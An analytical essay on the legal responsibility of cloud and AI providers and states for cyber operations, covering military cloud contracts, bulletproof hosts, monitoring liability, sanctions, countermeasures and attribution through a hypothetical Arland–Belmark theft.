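A company with a military contract knows who its customer is but, like a provider deceived by a spy, may not know how the customer uses its service.

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from across Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that the military used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but also that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

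After the report, Microsoft opened another review. It examined its own business records, which included data on the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It did not read the unit's files, because it had promised customers privacy. On 25 September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It kept other contracts with the Israeli military.

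The cut-off may not have ended the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to use Amazon's cloud. But the case weakens the argument that a provider must read customers' files to detect abuse, because storage use and support requests can be enough to raise concern. Even so, Microsoft looked closely only after journalists had told it what to look for.

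The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish three ways in which a company may be involved in harm:

| Involvement | Possible example | What the principles ask |
|---|---|---|
| Causing it | The company's own staff spy on dissidents | Stop, and help to provide a remedy |
| Contributing to it | The company adapts a system to help police find dissidents | Stop contributing, use its influence over the police, and help to provide a remedy |
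| A direct link through its services | A customer misuses an ordinary cloud account without the company's help | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm |

Under the principles, a company should investigate these risks before and during a contract, and report on how it deals with them. If it lacks influence, it should try to get more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. The principles are not binding law, and Arland's victims can't sue a company merely for disregarding them. Their advantage is that a company is expected to look for harm, whereas its liability for complicity depends mostly on what it already knew.

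Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* says that companies supplying cloud storage and AI to armed forces should likewise consider the risk of complicity when they vet their customers. Wilmshurst and colleagues add that companies may need internal rules on when staff must refer a worrying contract to someone more senior.

Anthropic tried to set limits in advance through its terms with the US Defense Department, which excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Officials argued that the law and the government, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic replied that AI could turn scattered but lawfully obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human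 involvement.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label generally associated with suppliers from hostile countries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation under a different law in place while it considered the case.

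The government had a reasonable point about democratic control. An army can't easily plan an operation if a supplier may object halfway through, and voters did not elect Anthropic's managers. But a government can choose another supplier without punishing the one that refused. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should use their influence over customers, and few will do so if they could lose their other business too.

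Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the principles, which apply to everyone regardless of nationality. The ban on mass domestic surveillance would not have protected people in Belmark from American spies, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

A contract that permits "all lawful uses" would not fully protect the supplier. A war crime is not a lawful use, and an executive who knew that a customer was committing one could not rely on the customer's assurance that it was legal.

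### Engineers who maintain military systems

In wartime, company staff face another risk. Civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only for as long as they do so. According to the Lieber Institute, guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions:

- The person's act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity.
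- It must directly cause that harm.
- It must be designed to support one side against the other.

An engineer in an Arland command post who adjusts an AI system during an attack on Belmark's radar might meet all three criteria. A programmer in another country who fixes a general fault for thousands of customers probably would not, because the work is too remote from any particular attack and she did not do it to help Arland.

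Participants in a workshop described by the Lieber Institute disagreed about how long an engineer posted with troops loses her protection from attack. Some thought she loses it only while she is updating, retraining or otherwise changing the system. Others thought she participates in hostilities for as long as she is available to do this work. On that view, Belmark's forces might lawfully attack her even while she is eating dinner, perhaps throughout her contract.

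The narrower view protects civilians better and fits the idea that they lose protection because of what they do. Supporters of the broader view can reply that an army relies on an engineer who is on call, and that she may need only minutes to fix a fault. Governments disagree in a similar way about when civilian hackers regain protection. Chatham House reports that many follow the Red Cross in restoring it after each hostile act, while the United States requires the civilian to clearly withdraw from the fighting. The law presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

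Most of the workshop's participants thought that an engineer could lose protection even if she worked from a country outside the war. They also thought an attack on her there was unlikely, because it would raise other legal problems, including violating that country's sovereignty.

Losing protection from attack and committing a crime are separate legal matters. An engineer who helps with a lawful attack on a radar may become a lawful target without committing a war crime. An executive far from the fighting may be guilty of assisting a war crime while remaining protected from attack.

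### Hosts that look away

A bulletproof host may know very little about any single customer, because its customers pay for anonymity. Governments therefore look for evidence that the host knew its business served criminals.

In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host used by the ransomware group LockBit. According to the US Treasury, a Lebanese company complained that a Zservers IP address was involved in an attack, and Zservers' administrators responded by giving the customer using it a new one. An honest company can overlook a complaint, but this response is hard to explain innocently.

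That July, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a web-hosting company in St Petersburg. The Treasury said Aeza had served ransomware criminals, an online drug market, and password thieves whose targets included American defence companies. Researchers had also traced part of Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign, to Aeza's network.

In November the three governments sanctioned Media Land, another St Petersburg host, whose customers included LockBit. The Treasury cited evidence about individual managers. It said that Aleksandr Volosovik, who ran the company, had advertised its services on criminal forums and helped customers fix technical problems. One colleague collected customers' payments, and another allegedly knew about the illegal business and helped Volosovik with legal and financial matters.

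Sanctioned hosts can keep operating under other names. On the same day, the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that Aeza had allegedly used to move its internet addresses after the July sanctions.

In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a hosting company, and the two brothers who ran it, accusing them of enabling cyberattacks and influence operations by Russian state-sponsored groups. Security researchers found that Stark had already begun moving its network to other companies.

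Sanctions require much less proof than a conviction, as a German case shows. The operators of CyberBunker ran servers in a former military bunker and hosted drug markets and other criminal sites. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight of them over their part in a criminal organisation. It did not convict them of aiding the roughly 249,000 offences their customers had committed, because prosecutors had not proved that the operators knew about the individual crimes.

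Arland's host could benefit from the same distinction. Belmark might be able to show that the host served criminals and ignored complaints, but not that it knew about the electricity company. That could be enough for sanctions, or for a charge based on the criminal business as a whole, but not for complicity in this theft.

### Whether monitoring increases a provider's legal risk

If liability depends on knowledge, a provider's lawyers might advise it not to look too closely at how customers use its service. American courts created a similar incentive in the 1990s. In 1991 one court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory publication it had not reviewed. In 1995 another treated CompuServe's rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards, which left Prodigy with the greater legal risk. Congress responded in 1996 with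 Section 230, which protects online services from many claims over what their users post.

A recent case makes the worry more concrete for AI. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in Canada over violent content but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The family of a wounded girl sued OpenAI, arguing that it had known about the danger. If OpenAI had never examined the account, the family would have had to argue instead that it should have done so.

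How much monitoring increases the risk depends on what the provider does with the results. These are some invented dates for the Belmark case:

| Day | What the provider knows | Its position if it keeps serving the account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hackers sometimes misuse its model | Fairly safe under Taamneh |
| 10 | An automatic filter has flagged the reseller, but no employee has looked | Lawyers could dispute whether the company knows anything yet |
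| 14 | An investigator recognises an attack on the electricity company | It has specific knowledge and needs a good reason to wait |
| 45 | A manager has kept the account open for its revenue | A plaintiff can argue that it chose to help |

Monitoring creates most of the provider's risk on day 14, but it also gives the provider a chance to avoid its day 45 position. If the provider closes the account and warns the victim, its records will help its defence. If it never monitors, it may avoid specific knowledge, but it could face a negligence claim for harm it did nothing to stop.

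Deliberate ignorance is not a reliable defence either. American courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if that person believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A provider that switched off its filters after they kept flagging one reseller would risk being treated as knowing what the reseller was doing. The main weakness of a rule based on knowledge is that a provider that had never built good filters might be harder to hold liable.

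A safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, could reduce this problem. There are several models:

- The EU's Digital Services Act provides that a hosting service does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith. Once it knows about such content, it must act promptly.
- The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems for threats and sharing what they found under the law's rules.
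- SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have given AI developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body approved by the state had certified them.

The California bill would have protected much more than a search for misuse. Developers would have chosen and paid their certifiers, who might have competed by being lenient. An injured person could also have lost a claim because the developer held a certificate, even if the developer had handled that case badly.

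Some critics would prefer that liability not depend on what a company knew. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for some harms from AI, under which a developer can owe compensation even if it took reasonable care. The developer would then gain nothing by remaining ignorant and could save money by preventing harm. But in spying cases, a provider might have to pay for a theft by a foreign intelligence service that had deceived it, and smaller companies might be unable to get insurance.

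A narrower safe harbour seems better for operations like Arland's. It could stop plaintiffs from using the mere fact of monitoring against a provider, and protect warnings to victims and the police. It could also allow a short period for investigation, with a longer one if the police asked in writing for the account to stay open. The provider could then investigate on day 14 without fearing that doing so had made it liable. The manager who kept the account open until day 45 for its revenue would have no protection.

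## What states do after they have named a culprit

A lawsuit against a company can take years, and Belmark's government will probably want to respond to Arland sooner. How far it can lawfully go depends largely on what it can prove. This table starts with the responses that need the least evidence:

| Response | What the government or company needs | Problem on shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
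| Account ban | The account the intruder used | The intruder moves to another model, and a reseller's other customers lose access |
| Seizure of domains or devices | The domains or devices, and a court order | One relay network disappears and others remain |
| Indictment | Named people, and evidence a court will accept | The account may belong to somebody innocent |
| Sanctions and expulsions | A political finding about who was responsible | Sanctions on a host also affect its lawful customers |
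| Countermeasure | Legal attribution to a state, and a breach of international law | The response may harm other customers and violate a third state's rights |
| Self-defence | An armed attack | The same, with more people at risk |

The order is approximate. A government can expel a diplomat at any time without explaining why, so an expulsion legally needs no evidence. But Belmark would look foolish if it expelled Arland's diplomats before deciding that Arland was to blame.

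### Bans and seizures

A provider can ban an account as soon as it recognises the misuse, but the ban may harm the wrong party. If the contractor used a key stolen from a hospital, the hospital loses its service while the contractor switches to another model. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* points out that Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, only because the group used a proprietary model, and predicts that such groups will turn to open models.

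A judge must approve a seizure but does not have to decide whether a state was responsible. In September 2024 the FBI took control of the servers behind a Chinese company's relay network and sent commands that disabled the malicious software on the hijacked devices. Somebody tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's equipment with traffic, but failed. The Department of Justice says that officials tested the commands extensively beforehand, and that the operation did not affect the devices' normal functions or collect their contents.

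Less careful seizures can do a lot of damage. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order to take over domains belonging to No-IP, a company that both criminals and ordinary customers used to give their computers fixed web addresses. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but a technical error also cut off many ordinary customers.

Even a successful seizure removes only one network. According to Uren, the United States has disrupted three relay networks used by Chinese state hackers since December 2023:

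| Network | Known to have operated since | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| KV | February 2022 | December 2023 |
| Raptor Train | May 2020 | September 2024 |
| QTFY's network | Start date unclear, though the group has worked for the state since at least 2018 | August 2026 |

All of these networks had probably been worth building by the time they closed. Lumen, which discovered the first two, reports that JDY, a sister of the KV network, has more than doubled in size since the first disruption. This suggests that China still has plenty of devices to hide behind, but it does not prove that the seizure achieved nothing, because JDY might have grown anyway.

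Volunteer groups also recover quickly. In July 2025 police in eleven European countries and the United States acted against NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic. The operation led to two arrests and seven warrants, and badly damaged the group's infrastructure. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that the group was back within a week, more active than before and more focused on critical infrastructure.

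### Charging people who stay at home

The United States has indicted foreign government hackers since 2014, when it charged five Chinese army officers. None of the five has stood trial. At a meeting RUSI held in September 2025, former American officials defended naming individuals, arguing that a group can dissolve or change its name, whereas a person keeps the same identity and contacts for years.

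The people a state hires seem to be easier to catch than its officers. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's FSB and two hackers over a huge theft of data from Yahoo. Canada arrested one of the hackers, Karim Baratov, and an American court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The officers never appeared in court. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom the United States accuses of hacking for Chinese state security while working at a Shanghai company. Two cases don't show how often an indictment leads to an arrest, but an employee of Arland's contractor might reasonably avoid travelling to countries such as Italy.

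Britain rarely follows the American example of charging foreign intelligence officers. RUSI explains that British prosecutors need strong evidence to bring charges and see little prospect of an arrest. Britain therefore relies more on sanctions.

### Sanctions

Most cyber sanctions freeze a person's assets and ban that person from entering the country that imposes the sanctions. These measures are generally unfriendly but lawful, so the government imposing them does not have to prove that a state broke international law. The EU's rules specify that putting a hacker on its sanctions list does not attribute the attack to a state. The EU still needs a solid factual basis for each listing, because people on the list can challenge their listing in court.

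Britain has used cyber sanctions more than the EU. By March 2026 it had listed about 82 people and 13 entities, compared with the EU's 17 and four (Lausberg 2026, *Cyber sanctions*). All 27 EU members must agree to each listing, and many are reluctant to share the intelligence behind it. The EU took until 2025 to sanction the Russians responsible for attacks on Estonia in 2020.

The EU has since become more active. EU Cyber Direct's *The risk of making offensive cyber the new shiny silver bullet* notes that a later round brought the list to 19 people and seven entities, and was the first to name companies in China's state-linked hacking industry. *Cyber-Attacks Regime*, from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, records another eight people and four entities in July. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) announced one more entity in November. If the EU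 has not removed any names, its list now has 27 people and 12 entities.

Sanctioning more people does not necessarily add pressure, because some of them may already be under sanctions elsewhere. In November, the EU also sanctioned 24 employees of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm, under separate rules. Britain had already sanctioned 22 of them (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*).

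The participants in RUSI's meeting thought the effects depended on the target:

| Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Russian intelligence officers | Little, and some received praise at home |
| Iranian hackers | Less access to Western technology and finance |
| North Korean hackers | The thefts continue, but turning stolen cryptocurrency into money is harder |
| Chinese individuals | Little direct effect |
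| Criminal groups | Partners leave, and the group has to keep changing its name |

The evidence is plausible but fairly weak, because it comes from a private discussion that included officials who had worked on such policies, and because sanctions often coincided with seizures and police operations. Lausberg found very little data on how much money the EU's cyber sanctions have frozen. Chatham House also considers the effects hard to measure.

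Sanctions announcements can sound more legally precise than they are. In July 2026 the EU and Britain adopted cyber sanctions in parallel for the first time. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the targets as operating under Russia's "instruction, direction or control, or in support of its strategic objectives". The first half of this phrase closely follows Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, but the second half also covers mere sympathisers, and a reader can't tell which half applies to a particular hacker.

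It also matters which part of a government Belmark names. Rottinger and colleagues linked the failed attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025 to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In July Britain blamed a centre of the FSB for it, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The choice of agency doesn't affect Russia's legal responsibility, since both are organs of the state. But if Belmark named the wrong one, it might sanction officers who had nothing to do with the attack.

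### The conditions for countermeasures

If Arland has broken international law, Belmark may respond with a countermeasure, breaking one of its own obligations to Arland. The Articles on State Responsibility set strict conditions:

- **Purpose.** Belmark may try to make Arland stop, restore the earlier situation or pay compensation, but not punish it.
- **Warning.** Belmark must first call on Arland to comply, tell it what is coming and offer to negotiate. It can skip the last two steps if it urgently needs to protect its rights. Britain says it need not always give notice of a covert response.
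- **Target.** Belmark may suspend only obligations that it owes to Arland.
- **Proportionality.** The response must be commensurate with the injury, considering how serious the wrong was and which rights are at stake.
- **Reversibility.** As far as possible, Belmark must choose a measure that lets it resume the obligation later. Blocking a server's traffic for a week is therefore better than wiping its disks.
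- **Limits.** Belmark may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or search Arland's embassy.
- **End.** Belmark must stop once Arland has complied.

A countermeasure need not be the same kind of act as the wrong it answers. Chatham House gives the examples of freezing the responsible state's assets and disabling the servers behind an attack. It is hard to know how often governments do either as a countermeasure, because they rarely use the term and tend to keep cyber responses secret. Brazil, China and Cuba are more cautious about applying the law on countermeasures to cyber operations.

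A dispute over the Danube shows how a proportionality test can apply to a shared resource. Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had broken their treaty, but held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. Shutting down a whole cloud data centre to stop one customer could face a similar objection.

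Belmark would also act at its own risk. The International Law Commission's commentary says that a state that takes countermeasures based on a mistaken assessment may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. If Belmark acted on a 60% chance that Arland gave the order, and the contractor turned out to have been working for a rival electricity company, Arland could demand compensation from Belmark.

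Private companies may soon carry out some responses. Uren reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration decided to recruit private-sector hackers against cybercriminals, although it did not say in its memo how it would choose the targets. Under Article 8, the United States would be responsible for any break-in it ordered, even if the server turned out to belong to someone innocent.

### When the server belongs to somebody else

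A countermeasure against Arland excuses only Belmark's breaches of obligations it owes to Arland. The International Law Commission distinguishes incidental losses from violations of a third state's rights. If Belmark suspends a trade agreement with Arland, a foreign company that supplies Arland's exporters may lose business, but that loss alone doesn't give the company's government a legal claim. If Belmark breaks an obligation it owes directly to that government's country, it can't justify the breach as a countermeasure against Arland.

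Suppose the contractor rents space in a cloud region, a group of data centres that a provider runs in one area. A hospital and a payroll company use the same machines. An attack that disables the region could stop the hospital's work and violate the rights of the country where the data centres are, and the contractor could still restore its files from a copy elsewhere. Asking the provider to close the contractor's account would do much less harm.

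Belmark could also ask the country's government for consent, which would remove its legal complaint, but governments don't always want to ask. When the American military attacked Islamic State's online propaganda in 2016, some of it was on servers in allied countries, and officials in Washington argued over whether to warn those allies. A warning might have leaked, but not warning them might have angered governments whose help the United States needed.

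In an emergency, Belmark might be able to act without knowing who was responsible. Under the plea of necessity, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Chatham House notes that the state need not attribute the attack to anyone, which makes the plea useful against proxies. Belmark might rely on it to disable a foreign server that was about to shut down its hospitals, as long as this did not seriously harm another country's essential interests. It could hardly use the plea to recover plans that the contractor copied weeks ago.

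### Whether allies may join in

If Belmark lacks the skill to carry out a cyber countermeasure, it may ask a stronger ally to do it. Allies can already criticise Arland, expel its diplomats, impose most kinds of sanctions and share intelligence. The dispute is about whether an ally that Arland has not injured may break its own obligations to Arland.

In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice said that a state could not take countermeasures over wrongs done to another state. Any wrongs by Nicaragua against El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica could justify proportionate countermeasures by those countries, but not by the United States. In 2001, the International Law Commission left the question open because it found too little state practice to settle it.

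Governments disagree about whether states may take countermeasures in support of an injured ally. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that they should be able to. France rejected the idea the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that there was not enough state practice to support it. Costa Rica accepts such countermeasures if the injured state requests them, or if the wrongful act breaches an obligation owed to all states.

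Supporters of collective countermeasures, which are taken by states that were not themselves attacked, say that without them only countries with strong cyber forces can enforce the law. They can also point to Western governments' freezing of roughly $300 billion in Russian central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which many lawyers regard as a countermeasure by states that Russia had not attacked. Opponents fear that powerful countries would appoint themselves to punish others, and that one mistaken accusation would lead to several unlawful responses instead of one.

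As a middle course, the ally may be able to lend Belmark tools or technicians while Belmark takes the countermeasure itself. If Belmark is acting lawfully, the ally is not assisting a wrongful act. But the ally must still respect its own obligations to Arland, and if its officers run the operation, their role will be hard to describe as mere help.

*Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a coalition called the European Cyber Operations Group to respond to Russia's hybrid warfare. Any member that Russia had not injured would need to know whether international law lets uninjured states take countermeasures before it took an action that would be lawful only as a countermeasure.

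### Self-defence

Belmark may use force against Arland only in response to an armed attack, or with the UN Security Council's permission. The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, while the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can give rise to a right of self-defence. Stealing network plans would not count as an armed attack under either view, but a blackout that killed many people probably would.

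Any force Belmark uses in response must be necessary and proportionate, and Belmark must report it to the Security Council. Lawyers also disagree about how states may respond to attacks by proxies, according to Chatham House. Some would allow force against the proxy if the state where it operates is unable or unwilling to stop it, while others would allow force only if the attack is attributable to a state.

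The UN Security Council is unlikely to help much. According to Chatham House, it has never adopted a resolution specifically on malicious cyber operations. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on North Korea that described in detail the activities of one of the country's hacking groups.

### What public naming achieves

Public naming accompanies many of these responses and is sometimes the only one. Its defenders claim it deters attackers, helps victims protect themselves, develops the law or shows unity among allies.

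The best evidence for deterrence is probably the agreement that China and the United States reached in September 2015 not to steal companies' secrets for commercial gain. Washington had indicted the Chinese officers the year before and was threatening sanctions. RUSI reports that the threat of wider economic measures had some influence on the negotiations. The security company FireEye found that successful break-ins by China-based groups had been falling since mid-2014, soon after the indictment. But Xi Jinping was also reorganising the army, which may have contributed to the decline, and China's later hacking of American companies suggests that any effect was temporary.

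Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, say it is unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced the number or severity of attacks. Advocates of tougher measures could reply that governments have barely tried. Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) calls for genuine consequences for states, companies and individuals. GLOBSEC's *European cyber deterrence beyond resilience strategy* also calls for predictable and cumulative consequences, but warns that capable states often accept heavier consequences if they still gain enough from an operation.

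The available counts support the claim that governments respond rarely and separately. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a research project known as EuRepoC, recorded 179 operations against EU targets in 2025, down from 211 the year before. Rottinger and colleagues found

- no joint attribution by several countries of a specific operation against an EU target, compared with five for operations against other countries
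- 17 political responses by Germany, nine by France, eight by Italy and six by Poland
- one incident, a Chinese operation against the Czech foreign ministry, that drew a coordinated response from the EU.

The fall in operations doesn't show that deterrence is working. The number of EU organisations affected rose from 357 to 388, and the database includes only incidents that become public. By its own account, it probably hides much of China's activity, because one campaign against thousands of organisations may appear as a single entry. The counts also can't show what would have happened without the responses.

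In another EuRepoC analysis, most attributions came within four months of the start of an incident, though some took more than four years. The figures include accusations by security companies, so they are not a good guide to how quickly governments act. Slovakia, for example, has the largest share of attributions in the EU because a large security company is based there.

Speed matters most when the goal is to help other victims. *The Attribution Dividend*, from the German policy institute SWP, identifies practical opportunities to make attackers' tools less effective through forensic work and technical cooperation. This help with defense seems the most reliable benefit of naming a culprit, as long as the announcement includes indicators of compromise. A company can use a list of addresses even if it doesn't believe the accusation against Arland, though the government could also publish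 the list without naming anyone.

Naming culprits has done less to develop the law, because accusers seldom say which rule was broken. The Kyiv Independent's *EU imposes sanctions against Russian cyber war complex* reports that after the EU and British announcements of July 2026, NATO complained that Russia was disregarding "agreed international norms of responsible state behavior". Such statements may strengthen the voluntary norms, but they provide little evidence of what states believe the binding rules require.

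Joint attributions show which governments are willing to take the same side, though a government that doesn't join may still agree. In December 2025, nine EU members joined the United States in an advisory that linked NoName057(16) and another hacktivist group to the Russian state. Denmark did not take part, but nine days later it blamed the same groups for attacks on Danish targets. Rottinger and colleagues see this as a possible sign of poor coordination.

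Some would rather complain in private first. A chapter in the collection by Levite and colleagues criticises American accusations as inconsistent in their timing, language and consequences. It recommends something like the 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies reported dangerous manoeuvres to each other and met every year to discuss them. The agreement helped keep minor incidents from becoming public crises. A similar agreement would be harder to apply to hacking, because Arland can deny knowing the contractor, while neither navy could plausibly deny owning its ships.

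### One theft at three levels of proof

Suppose Belmark learns about the theft of its network plans in three stages. The theft itself stays the same, but the lawful responses change:

| What Belmark can prove | What it can add to its response | What it still cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| Which account and server the intruder used | A ban, a seizure and a public warning with indicators | Charges against a particular person |
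| That the contractor's two employees did it | Charges, sanctions on the firm and a demand that Arland investigate | A countermeasure on the ground that Arland ordered the theft |
| That Arland's intelligence service ordered it | Sanctions on the officers, expulsions and perhaps a countermeasure | Force |

At the first stage, Belmark asks the provider to close the reseller's account and keep its records. The stolen plans are on a criminal host's server in a fourth country, so Belmark asks that country's police to seize the server. Belmark does not need to mention Arland in either request.

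At the second stage, if Arland responds to the demand by arresting the employees, Belmark has little reason to go further. If Arland does nothing, France or Switzerland might say that Belmark can take a countermeasure over Arland's failure to act. But Belmark would still have to show that the theft was contrary to its rights, and the countermeasure would have to be proportionate to that failure rather than to the whole theft.

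At the third stage, Belmark has the intercepted order and can attribute the theft to Arland in law. It is tempted to break into the criminal host's server and delete the plans. Whether that would be lawful depends on Belmark's own view of sovereignty.

If Belmark believes that any unauthorised access violates sovereignty, Arland has wronged it and a countermeasure is possible. But by the same rule, breaking into the server would violate the fourth country's sovereignty, and Arland's wrong does not excuse that. If Belmark instead agrees with Britain that there is no such rule, it can probably delete the files without breaching international law, though perhaps not without breaching the fourth country's criminal law. But then the theft probably wasn't unlawful either, so Belmark has no basis for a countermeasure against Arland.

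On the first view, Belmark would do better to leave the server to the local police and suspend an obligation that it owes only to Arland. For example, if Belmark pays Arland each month under a treaty on a shared power line, it could demand that Arland return the plans and delete its copies, then withhold a proportionate part of the payments until Arland complies. No other customer would lose service, and if the accusation turned out to be wrong, Belmark could pay what it owed with interest.
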